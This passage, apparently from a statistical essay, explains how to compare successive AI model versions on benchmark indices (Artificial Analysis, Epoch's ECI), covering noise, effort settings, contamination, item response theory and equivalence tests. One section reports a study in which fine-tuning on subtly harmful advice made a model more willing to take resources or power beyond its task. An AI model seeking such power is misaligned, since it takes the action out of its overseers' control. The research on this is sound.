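The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the tasks need less memory. Providing five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points on 227 problems with ten attempts each. Segato advises scepticism about leads of under 3 percentage points on agentic coding tests unless the setups are documented and matched. A 3-point shift across the two Terminal-Benches changes the index by 0.75 points, and a 6-point shift changes it by 1.5. Artificial Analysis uses one setup for all models, so the setup should usually affect the gap between two versions by less than that. The 3-point rule is more useful for comparing a score from a developer's launch post with one from somebody else's test.

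Time limits make the score depend on speed. Each FrontierCode attempt has a limit on elapsed time, after which Artificial Analysis grades whatever is in the repository. If a developer's servers are overloaded in launch week, the new model gets less work done before the limit. More attempts that week would all be slowed in the same way.

Connection failures are a smaller source of error. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, manually reviews any that still fail, and doesn't publish results compromised by persistent faults. If a proprietary model's provider blocks a question everywhere, the model can lose credit for it, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. For scale, a model with a score of 58 would drop about 0.6 points if it lost 1% of its attempts at random on every test.

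Kaplan points out that providers also change the models behind an unchanged name. Researchers cited by Kaplan tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Three attempts in one afternoon cannot reveal a change that happens the following month. Segato recommends running tests at several times and on several days, and says that success rates seem to vary with the time of day, although nobody at Anthropic had measured this formally.

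Kaplan's method includes a good check for all of these faults, which is to measure the same model twice and confirm that the difference is zero within the noise. For the index, this would mean retesting the old version in the week the new one comes out. If the old version's score has changed by more than it varies between reruns, then the servers, the sandbox or the model served under that name has changed, and the comparison should use the retest score.

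### Which effort settings to compare

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at max, and this 23-point gap is far larger than any error discussed so far. Two versions therefore can't be compared meaningfully without knowing the effort setting used for each. The gap also depends on the tests in the index. According to Artificial Analysis, the gap between low and max grew from 20 to 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol between versions 4.3 and 5 of the index.

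The simplest rule is to compare models at the same effort label, such as max with max, but each developer decides what its labels mean and can change that between versions. At max effort, Sonnet 5.5 scored 18 points more than Sonnet 5 in September. *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 also used more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested. Some of the 18 points may therefore come from longer reasoning, which the older model was not set to do. Comparing default settings has the same weakness, since GPT-6 Astra defaults to medium and Claude Opus 5 to high.

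Comparing models at equal numbers of tokens would hold the amount of reasoning roughly constant. This works best within one family of models, because developers split text into tokens differently and a token from a larger model takes more computation. It can also mislead buyers about cost. When GPT-5.5 came out in April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used about 40% fewer tokens on the index than its predecessor but cost about 20% more to run. The price per token must have roughly doubled (1.2/0.6 = 2), so an equal number of tokens would have cost twice as much.

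Matching models by cost can reverse a result. On version 5, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points when both ran at max effort, where Opus cost $10.04 per task and Sol cost $1.27. At low effort, Opus cost $0.98 per task, close to Sol's price at max, but trailed Sol at max by 20 points. Matching by cost makes sense for someone with a budget, but it is a poor way to measure technical progress because a developer can improve its position by cutting the price without changing the model.

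None of the three matches is right for every purpose. Comparing max against max is a reasonable way to show what a developer's best model can do at any price, with the cost printed next to the score. Plotting score against cost for every setting of both versions is a safer way to judge whether a new version is better in general. If the new version's curve is higher throughout, the choice of match hardly matters. If the curves cross, the new version is better only above or below a certain budget.

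### Why scores from different index versions cannot be subtracted

The index went through seven revisions between August and November 2026, some of which replaced several tests at once. Suppose that a reader takes new version B's score on the new index and subtracts old version A's score on the old one. The result is the sum of two differences:

(B on the new index − A on the new index) + (A on the new index − A on the old index)

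When two models are scored on different versions of an index, the difference between their scores combines the gap between the models with the effect of changing the test. The second part can be as large as the first. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for this, because the effect differs between models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, and also 58 on version 5. Those two scores are averages over different tests, and the average cost per task rose from $5.98 to $10.04 between them.

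Revising an index can substantially change the gap between models. The leader was 3 points ahead of the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on version 4.3 and 12 points ahead on version 5, where Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights. Two components account for more than half of the 12-point gap. Kimi was 31 percentage points behind Opus on HLE-Diamond, which added 3.1 index points to the gap, and 25 behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, which added 3.75. Terminal-Bench-Science was new in version 5, and HLE-Diamond had replaced an older form of the same exam. Kimi scored highest of all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which stayed in the index with the same weight.

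Open-weight models appeared to fall 9 points behind over those weeks because the index had started to measure more of what they do badly. Each gap is an accurate average for its own set of tests, so neither is the true one. A change of tests can also separate models that were tied.

Comparing two models across a revision of the index requires scoring both on the new tests. Artificial Analysis does this for current models, but not for all the old ones. Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress since 2023, stopped using the index in November and switched to Epoch AI's because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5.

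Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 and describes it as one scale that stays consistent over time, so that readers can compare models released years apart. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each test-taker's ability and each test's difficulty. It can place two models that never took the same test on one scale, provided that other models took both models' tests and so connect them. The result depends on these connecting tests instead of on the weights, and an error in one of them can affect every comparison that relies on it. The chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows only the highest-scoring effort variant of each model, so the progress it shows includes any gains from longer reasoning.

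### Contamination and tuning to public tests

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data. It is a particular problem for comparing versions because a public test's tasks spread through discussions, solutions and copies, so a version trained later is more likely to have been trained on them. This raises the newer model's score on every rerun without making it better at new tasks of the same kind. Models can also look up answers during the test. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found that scores on a public coding test fell sharply once models could no longer retrieve the published fixes.

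A developer can tune to a test without having its answers, either by training on similar tasks or by building several candidate models and releasing the one with the best scores. Before launching Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. If 27 candidates are equally good, the highest score among them will on average be about two standard errors too high. Messing calculates that choosing the best of 27 would add 56 Elo points if a single AI judge with a single prompt did the voting, and 32 points with three judges and five prompts.

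Private tests are the main defence against these errors. If a developer picks the luckiest of 27 candidates on public tasks, that luck doesn't carry over when someone else tests the model on tasks it has never seen. Version 4.2 of the index doubled the weight of held-out material to 40%, and it is now 60%. For AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis deleted the 600 questions it had published. Scores on the revised test's net scale were 2 points lower on average, but the median fall was 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. This would be expected if some models had learned the public questions, but it isn't proof, because the same revision also removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones.

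Outsiders can't audit hidden tasks, so flaws like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro may go unnoticed for longer. Hiding tasks also gives only partial protection, because testing a proprietary model requires sending the questions to servers that its developer usually controls, and the developer can still train the model on the same general type of work.

The wider open-weight gap in version 5 is weak evidence that developers had tuned open-weight models to public tests. The two components with the widest gaps, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, are also public, but they were new or recently revised, so developers had little time to train on them. The gaps could instead be wide because these tests are harder in ways that expose real weaknesses.

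### The same ranking with different distances

Revising a test can change the gaps between model versions even if their ranking hardly changes, so a stable ranking, though often offered as reassurance, is weak evidence that the gaps are unchanged. For example, three successive versions could score 40, 50 and 52 on the original test and 40, 44 and 52 on the revised one. Their order is the same, but the gap between the last two grows from 2 points to 8.

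Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found this effect in real benchmark data. To estimate how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of capability, Zhu fitted a capability scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models, using a form of item response theory. Ten benchmarks serve as anchors that connect older models to newer ones. Zhu checked whether models of equal overall capability scored differently on an anchor depending on their release year, which could be a sign of contamination. They did on six of the nine anchors that Zhu could check.

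Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six. The rankings of 496 models on the two scales had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The estimated price decline nevertheless changed a great deal. It also depended on how Zhu treated the uncertainty in each model's capability:

| Treatment of uncertain capability estimates | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, six removed |
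|---|---|---|
| Take the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards the average of similar models | 53% | 30% |
| Draw many plausible values for each model (the method planned in advance) | 40% | 29% |

The models on sale improved by almost the same amount on both scales, about 1.5 standard deviations, but the distance between cheap and expensive models differed. With the first row's method, one standard deviation of capability corresponded to about twice as large a difference in price when all ten anchors were included.

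The six anchors may not be contaminated, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to a benchmark. Zhu also notes that the list of suspect anchors came from the same study, and that the change in the rate could be zero under the method planned in advance. The result still shows that two capability scales can rank models in almost exactly the same order but put different distances between them.

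Even the agreement on order is looser than a rank correlation of 0.998 might seem to imply. With 496 models, that correlation is consistent with a typical shift of about nine places. It is so high because the list runs from very weak models to very strong ones, and no revision will rank the very weak above the very strong. Two successive versions of one model are often close together on such a list and may be fewer than nine places apart.

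## How the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates capability and its uncertainty

Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting one statistical model to benchmark scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports, without fixed weights for the benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) and uses item response theory, as does Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The ECI treats AI models as test-takers and each benchmark as one question with a score between 0 and 1.

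### From different benchmarks to one scale

The equation that Epoch AI uses for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, which is the number Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is its slope. The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch gives two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, as an example:

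| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models of similar capability well, but only within a narrow range.

To see how models with no benchmark in common end up on one scale, take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a hard one with a difficulty of 155, both with a slope of 0.1. One model takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%. Another takes only the hard one and scores 38%. Solving the equation for capability gives

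*C* = *D* + ln(score/(1 − score))/*a*,

which puts both models at about 150. The difficulties themselves come from models that took both tests. If a third model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one, the two difficulties must be about 25 points apart. In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit needs many overlapping results. Epoch includes old tests such as GSM8K and MMLU, as Epoch AI explained when it introduced the index, partly because they extend the scale back to earlier models.

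The equation uses capability and difficulty only through their difference, so its predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch added 10 to every *C* and *D*, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, to 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and its points are not comparable to those on the Artificial Analysis scale.

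According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, a gain of 2 points would correspond to tasks about a third longer (2^(2/5) ≈ 1.32).

### The Bayesian fit

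Epoch originally estimated the index's uncertainty with a bootstrap, which refits the model many times to resampled data, but has since switched to a Bayesian fit. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the change was made to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. It seems to have reached the published index in autumn 2026. Data that Epoch downloaded on 1 September still came with 500 bootstrap samples, and by 17 November a critic was calling the index "newly Bayesian".

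A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to produce a posterior. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, so they favor no value within it. The fit also ignores release dates, developers and training compute, so it doesn't assume that a new version is better than its predecessor. That assumption would weaken the result as evidence of improvement.

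Real scores scatter around the expected score. Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves that covers only values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the expected score *μ* and its standard deviation is

2*σ*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)),

where *σ* is a noise level that the fit estimates separately for each benchmark. If *σ* is 0.10, scores typically land about 10 percentage points from an expected score of 50%, and about 6 points from an expected score of 90%.

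Software then draws at least 4,000 plausible sets of values from the posterior. Each set contains a capability for every model and a difficulty, slope and noise level for every benchmark. Within each draw, Epoch converts the raw capabilities to the published scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (*C* − *C*(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))/(*C*(GPT-5) − *C*(Claude 3.5 Sonnet))

A model's published ECI is the average over the draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

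The index fixes the scores of two anchor models, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An older Epoch AI table, made with bootstrap samples in which the anchors could still move, gives GPT-5 an interval of 147.3 to 156.3 and GPT-5.5 Pro one of 158.4 to 170.3. In the September data, GPT-5 is an anchor fixed at exactly 150, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159.0 to 164.9, half as wide as before. Fixing the anchors is probably the main cause, though new benchmark results may have contributed.

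### What the noise term covers

At its midpoint, the logistic curve rises by *a*/4 per ECI point. A score that is 5 percentage points too high therefore raises the capability estimate by 0.05/(0.08/4) = 2.5 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and by 0.05/(0.21/4) ≈ 1 point on one with a slope of 0.21. Away from the midpoint the curve is flatter, so the same error does more damage. Combining the curve with the noise formula gives an approximate standard error for the capability estimate from a single benchmark:

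SE(*C*) ≈ 2*σ*/(*a*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)))

With *σ* = 0.10, the centre of Epoch's prior for the typical noise level, the standard errors in ECI points are:

| Expected score | Slope 0.21 | Slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 25 |

The bottom row shows the effect of saturation. If a model is expected to score 99% on a test, its score gives almost no information about its capability, even if the test has thousands of questions.

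A noise level of 10 points is much larger than ordinary sampling error. On a benchmark with 500 tasks, a model that solves half of them has a standard error of 2.2 points, which would account for only 5% of the variance. The rest comes from other factors that make a model score higher or lower on a benchmark than its general capability predicts. One model may be unusually good at mathematics, another may work better with the test harness, and a third may have been trained on similar tasks. Different testers may also have used different settings.

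The ECI's interval therefore accounts for the choice of benchmarks, a broader source of chance variation than reruns or new tasks. The calculations for the Artificial Analysis index left this source out. This is also why repeating the same benchmark doesn't narrow the ECI's interval much.

Adding benchmarks reduces the uncertainty. Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% to include a model. Four benchmarks at their midpoints with a slope of 0.21 give a standard error of 0.95 ECI points, or a 90% interval of ±1.6. With a slope of 0.08, the interval is ±4.1. If two versions each took four of the steeper benchmarks, the standard error of the gap would be 1.35 points and the minimum detectable difference 3.8 points. Detecting a true gap of one point 80% of the time would take about 57 such benchmarks for each version. These figures treat the difficulties and slopes as known, so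 real comparisons need somewhat more benchmarks.

The width of each published interval reflects how much information is available about the model. In September, the interval was 3.6 points wide for Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 points wide for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (140.5 to 157.8).

### Comparing two versions

Each posterior draw contains a capability for both versions, so the probability that the new version is more capable is the share of draws in which its capability is higher. If that is 3,480 of 4,000 draws, the probability is 87%, given the data and the model. Subtracting the two capabilities in every draw also gives a credible interval for the gap. Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so Epoch requires the full set to carry as much information as at least 400 independent draws. At that minimum, simulation error alone could shift a probability near 50% by about 2.5 percentage points.

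Comparing the two published intervals doesn't give the same answer, because the two models' errors are partly shared. Suppose the fit underestimates the distance between the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, by 5%. A model that should score 168 then scores 170.0, and one that should score 170 scores 172.1. Both scores are about 2 points too high, but the gap between them grows only from 2 to 2.1. Subtracting one score from the other removes nearly all of the shared error, as in a paired comparison on one benchmark.

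Epoch's September data include intervals for several successive versions, but not the correlations between them. The last two columns below treat the errors as normally distributed and calculate the probability that the newer version is more capable, once with independent errors and once with a correlation of 0.8, which is only an illustrative value:

| Older version | Newer version | Gap | Independent errors | Correlation 0.8 |
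|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1: 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | Muse Spark 1.2: 155.2 (153.4–157.8) | 0.8 | 67% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6: 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | Claude Opus 4.7: 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | 1.0 | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7: 155.9 (154.1–157.7) | Claude Opus 4.8: 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 1.8 | 86% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4: 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | GPT-5.5: 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 2.2 | 87% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5: 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 2.4 | 85% | 99% |
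| Claude Opus 4.8: 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | Claude Opus 5: 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 3.9 | 96% | over 99% |

The intervals overlap in all six rows. For the three gaps near 2 points, the evidence could range from suggestive to nearly conclusive, depending on a correlation that is not in the table of scores but could be calculated from the joint draws.

Comparing a model with an anchor requires no such assumption. GPT-5 is fixed at 150, so subtracting 150 from the interval for GPT-5.1 (148.55 to 150.84) gives an interval for the gap between the two models. GPT-5.1 could be anywhere from 1.45 points less capable than GPT-5 to 0.84 points more capable. The interval is unusually narrow because the models are so close on the scale.

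Joint draws capture only the shared errors that the statistical model includes. The fit treats the scatter of two models on one benchmark as independent, but successive versions from a developer often have the same strengths. If both versions were tested on the same benchmarks, those strengths largely cancel, and the calculated uncertainty of the gap is too large. The calculated uncertainty is too small when the older version has mostly coding scores and the newer one mostly mathematics scores. The estimated gap then includes a difference between benchmarks, which the fit cannot separate from a difference in capability.

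### Perfect scores, missing scores and refits

The beta distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch clips scores before the fit, changing 100% to 99.9% and 0% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the index depends on the choice of clipping values.

The reason is that the fit works with the logarithm of the share of wrong answers. On that scale 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% are equally spaced, although they differ by less than one percentage point. Consider a model that scores 50% on four benchmarks with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.10. It also scores 100% on easier benchmarks with the same slope and noise, where its other results imply an expected score of 95%. Holding the benchmarks' difficulties, slopes and noise levels fixed, the perfect scores raise the best-fitting capability by these amounts:

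| 100% enters the fit as | One perfect score | Three perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 99.9% (Epoch's choice) | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 99.99% | 1.0 points | 2.2 points |

With three perfect scores, the arbitrary choice of decimal place moves the model's score by up to 1.6 points, as much as some of the gaps between successive versions in September. A full refit would give a different result, because the slopes and noise levels would adjust and more unsaturated results would dilute the effect. The objection is still sound in principle, because Epoch enters 99.9% for a perfect score regardless of how many questions were asked. A model that answers all of 30 questions correctly could easily have a true success rate of 92%, since 0.92³⁰ is about 8%, while 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000 practically rule that out. A likelihood based on the number of correct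 answers and questions would distinguish the two cases without clipping, but it would need question counts for every benchmark.

Epoch assigns each model one ECI, using the model's best score on each benchmark across its variants. In the older table, Claude Opus 4.6 appears in at least five settings, from no thinking to max effort, all with an ECI of 155.55. Taking the best score is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do, but chance inflates that score. If five settings were equally good on a 500-question benchmark, the best of the five results would be about 2.6 percentage points too high on average. Near the midpoint, that corresponds to 0.5 ECI points at a slope of 0.21 and 1.3 at a slope of 0.08. A version tested in five settings therefore has a small advantage over a version tested in one.

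Developers can choose which results to publish. If a developer runs eight benchmarks with a noise level of 0.10 and reports only the four on which the model most exceeds its general level, those four scores will be on average 7 percentage points too high, which adds about 1.4 ECI points at a slope of 0.21. Epoch AI acknowledges the risk of cherry-picking and reduces it by adding its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are favorable to the model. This helps least just after a launch, when few outside results exist and most readers compare the new version with the old.

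Epoch fits all models together, so new data can also change old scores. In the older table, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0. By September their scores were 161.7 and 162.5, which reversed their order. Meta's Muse Spark fell by 2 points between the same two tables. GPT-5 nano at high effort scored 138.8 in another Epoch AI table and 141.1 in the September data. Some of these changes came from new results for the models themselves, but a model's score can change even without new results for it. The scores of two model versions are therefore comparable only if they come from the same fit, just as Artificial Analysis scores are comparable only within one version of that index.

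### Evidence that one dimension is too few

The equation gives each model a single capability, although Epoch's own data show that a model can be relatively stronger in one field than in another. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models' general ECI scores with their scores on domain indices, which use only benchmarks from one field. Most generations of Claude scored higher on software engineering than on the general index and lower on mathematics, although Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general score in mathematics.

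The pattern persisted in September. The figures come from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*:

| Model | General ECI | Software engineering ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra's mathematics ECI was 170, a record at the time. A score of 170 means that it did as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. It led by 2 points on the general index and trailed by 3 in software engineering. Domain indices need only two informative benchmarks per model, so they can be noisy, but a consistent pattern over several generations of Claude is hard to attribute to noise.

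When a model's skills are uneven, its general score depends on the mix of benchmarks it takes. Suppose a model performs at a level of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, and all benchmarks are equally informative. It would score about 167 on two benchmarks from each field, 168.5 on three in mathematics and one in software engineering, and 165.5 on the reverse mix. Two versions with identical skills could therefore score 3 points apart because they were tested on different benchmarks. The noise term widens the intervals to allow for this, but it treats a stable pattern of strengths and weaknesses as random.

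A four-axis extension of the index from September 2026 puts a number on the misfit. It gives each model four abilities instead of one:

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*)/(1 + e^(−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)))

Each *θ* is an ability, each *a* is a benchmark's weight on that ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *g* is the score expected from guessing. The four fitted abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. In a check that repeatedly predicts a score left out of the fit, the four-axis model beat the one-axis model by about 1,000 units of log-likelihood, with a standard error of 33, which is far too large a margin to be chance.

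However, using four axes doesn't give a better answer about successive versions. Only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits settled on different sets of axes. One assumption that stabilised the fits is that each release in a family tends to improve on the one before it. This helps fill gaps in the data, but it partly presupposes the answer to whether a new version improved. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed 18 older or small models differently on the agentic axis.

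A high general score is also weak evidence that a model meets a practical standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores at the time.

### What a series of releases adds

Small steps add up. OpenAI's main models after GPT-5 had these scores in the September data:

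| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 |

The first step was slightly negative, and the last two are uncertain judging by their intervals alone. But GPT-5 is an anchor, so the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol gives a total gain of 8.7 to 14.4 points over eleven months, which is more than any plausible error could explain.

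A trend line also uses the intermediate models. Epoch fitted one to the thirteen reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, and found a rise of 14 points a year. The records came 53 days apart on average, so the trend predicts a step of 2 points from one to the next. The models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.16 points, so the difference between two neighbours has an error of about 1.6 points (1.16 × √2), nearly as large as the step. These errors mostly average out over thirteen releases, and an ordinary line fit to the published values gives the slope a standard error of about 0.6 points a year.

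A change in the rate of progress is also hard to detect from a single pair of models. If progress doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the next record would beat the last by 4 points instead of 2, but an error of 1.6 points is too large for one pair to show that difference reliably. With the scatter above and a known start date for the change, two more records, or about three and a half months, would be enough to detect a doubling about 80% of the time. A 50% increase would take four records, or about seven months. In practice the start date is unknown, and detection takes longer because searching over many possible dates raises the chance of a false alarm.

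The Rosetta Stone paper tested acceleration using a single breakpoint at which a faster trend begins. Epoch AI describes this as a limitation, since real accelerations may be more gradual. Applying the approach to actual releases, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with an acceleration of 90% in April 2024. METR's time horizon, a separate measure, showed a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

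The evidence that progress accelerated is stronger than the evidence that reasoning models caused it. Epoch's later analysis found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, which suggests that reasoning was the cause. But the best non-reasoning score didn't rise steadily. It rose by 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. Much of the acceleration therefore came before or alongside the first reasoning models, which fits the April date better than September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview.

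A series of releases can't remove every error. If a stretched scale made every distance 5% too long, both rates would be 5% too high and their ratio would stay the same. An uneven scale is more serious because it can make steady progress look faster in one range than in another. Zhu's experiment shows that this can happen with real data, since dropping suspect benchmarks changed distances but hardly changed ranks. Contamination that grows from one release to the next would also look like progress, however many releases the series contains.

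An established trend can be used to judge whether a single new release is unusual. Extended to early November 2026, Epoch's September trend gives about 168 points, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, at the upper edge of that interval. If the trend had not changed, about one new record in twenty would score above the interval. The switch to the Bayesian fit may also have changed distances at the top of the scale, so a fair test would refit the old trend with the new method before comparing the new score with it.

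## When a tie or a small gap tells you something

A gap can fall short of statistical significance because the models are equally good or because the benchmark is too noisy to detect the difference between them, but people often report either case as a tie. Suppose a new version is truly 2 points better on the Artificial Analysis index. If the gap has a standard error of about 1.1 points, as estimated earlier, the measured gap will fall short of the 2.1-point threshold about 55% of the time. If the true gain is 1.5 points, it will fall short 72% of the time. A benchmark with a single task would almost never show a significant difference between two models, even when one is better.

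### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The reader first chooses an equivalence margin *m*, the largest gap they are willing to treat as no difference. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One checks whether the data rule out a gap of −*m* or lower, and the other whether they rule out a gap of +*m* or higher. The two versions count as equivalent only if both tests succeed, which happens when the whole 90% interval,

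gap ± 1.645 × SE,

lies between −*m* and +*m*. The interval is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail. The true gap can't lie beyond both margins at once, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still 5%.

For the index, the interval extends 1.8 points to either side of the measured gap. With a margin of 3 points, the results are:

| Measured gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±3 points? |
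|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 to 1.8 | no | yes |
| 1 | −0.8 to 2.8 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 to 3.8 | no | no |
| 3 | 1.2 to 4.8 | yes | no |
| 5 | 3.2 to 6.8 | yes | no |

A measured gap of zero therefore supports equivalence only for margins above about 1.8 points. Even equal versions rarely get identical scores, so with a margin of 2 points they would pass the equivalence test only 15% of the time. For them to pass 80% of the time, the margin would have to be 3.2 points. Showing with the same reliability that they are within one point of each other would take about ten times as many tasks.

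The reader has to choose the margin before looking at the result, because afterwards they can always find one wide enough. A small gap can also be both statistically significant and negligible. If a much larger test measured a gap of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.1, the difference would be real but well within a margin of 1 point.

A near-tie is most informative when the reader expected a large gap. In Willison's example, Qwen 3.8 27B nearly matched two models with about 28 and 63 times as many parameters. The standard error for models from different developers is about 1.4 points. If that also held for the index version at the time, the true deficit could be up to about 3.3 points. The scores make a deficit of 10 points very unlikely, though they don't show that the models are equal.

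### Equivalence tests on language models

Kaplan used this method in two 2026 studies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* examines techniques that make a model cheaper to run but may make its answers worse. An AI judge rated the answers on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set the margin at 0.3 points, smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable in pilot runs.

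The study also included two positive controls, cases with a known difference that the test should detect. Without them, a result of "no difference" could simply mean that the test can't detect anything. In both controls, the model stopped its computation partway through its layers, which had caused losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points in earlier runs. The test detected both losses and put them in the right order, although it measured them as about twice as large as predicted.

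Kaplan's second study looked at whether further training makes a model less safe. Kaplan trained copies of a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Each copy then answered 30 unrelated questions, in six wordings each, about whether it would take more resources or power than its task needed. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

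| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on (95% interval) | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 (−2.3 to 2.6) | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 (−3.3 to 1.5) | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 (−3.2 to 1.4) | −30.4 |
| 100% | −12.1 (−16.5 to −7.9) | −42.9 |

Kaplan uses ±5 percentage points as a reference for "no effect", but did not fix that margin before taking the measurements. With reasoning on, the first three copies pass. The copy with 75% harmful training appears equivalent to the one with none, yet it is 30 points worse with reasoning off. The pass is also less secure than the interval indicates, because the copies ran on different servers and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers.

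Another part of the study tested whether the models refused harmful requests. It had only 35 questions, and the minimum detectable difference for the copy with 75% harmful training was 14.7 points, so a serious decline could still produce a statistically insignificant result.

Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest margin of equivalence that the data would support, instead of a pass or fail. Readers can compare this bound with a margin of their own. For the Artificial Analysis index, the bound is roughly the measured gap plus 1.8 points.

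### Four kinds of tie

**Equal throughout.** Two versions may be equally good at everything the index tests. To show this, the 90% interval has to be inside the margin for the total and for each component. The index has too few tasks to do this precisely. Under the same assumptions as before, a component on which two versions score exactly the same supports equality only within these margins:

| Component | Smallest margin, in percentage points |
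|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 1.6 |
| HLE-Diamond | 2.7 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 3.5 |
| GDP.pdf | 4.9 |
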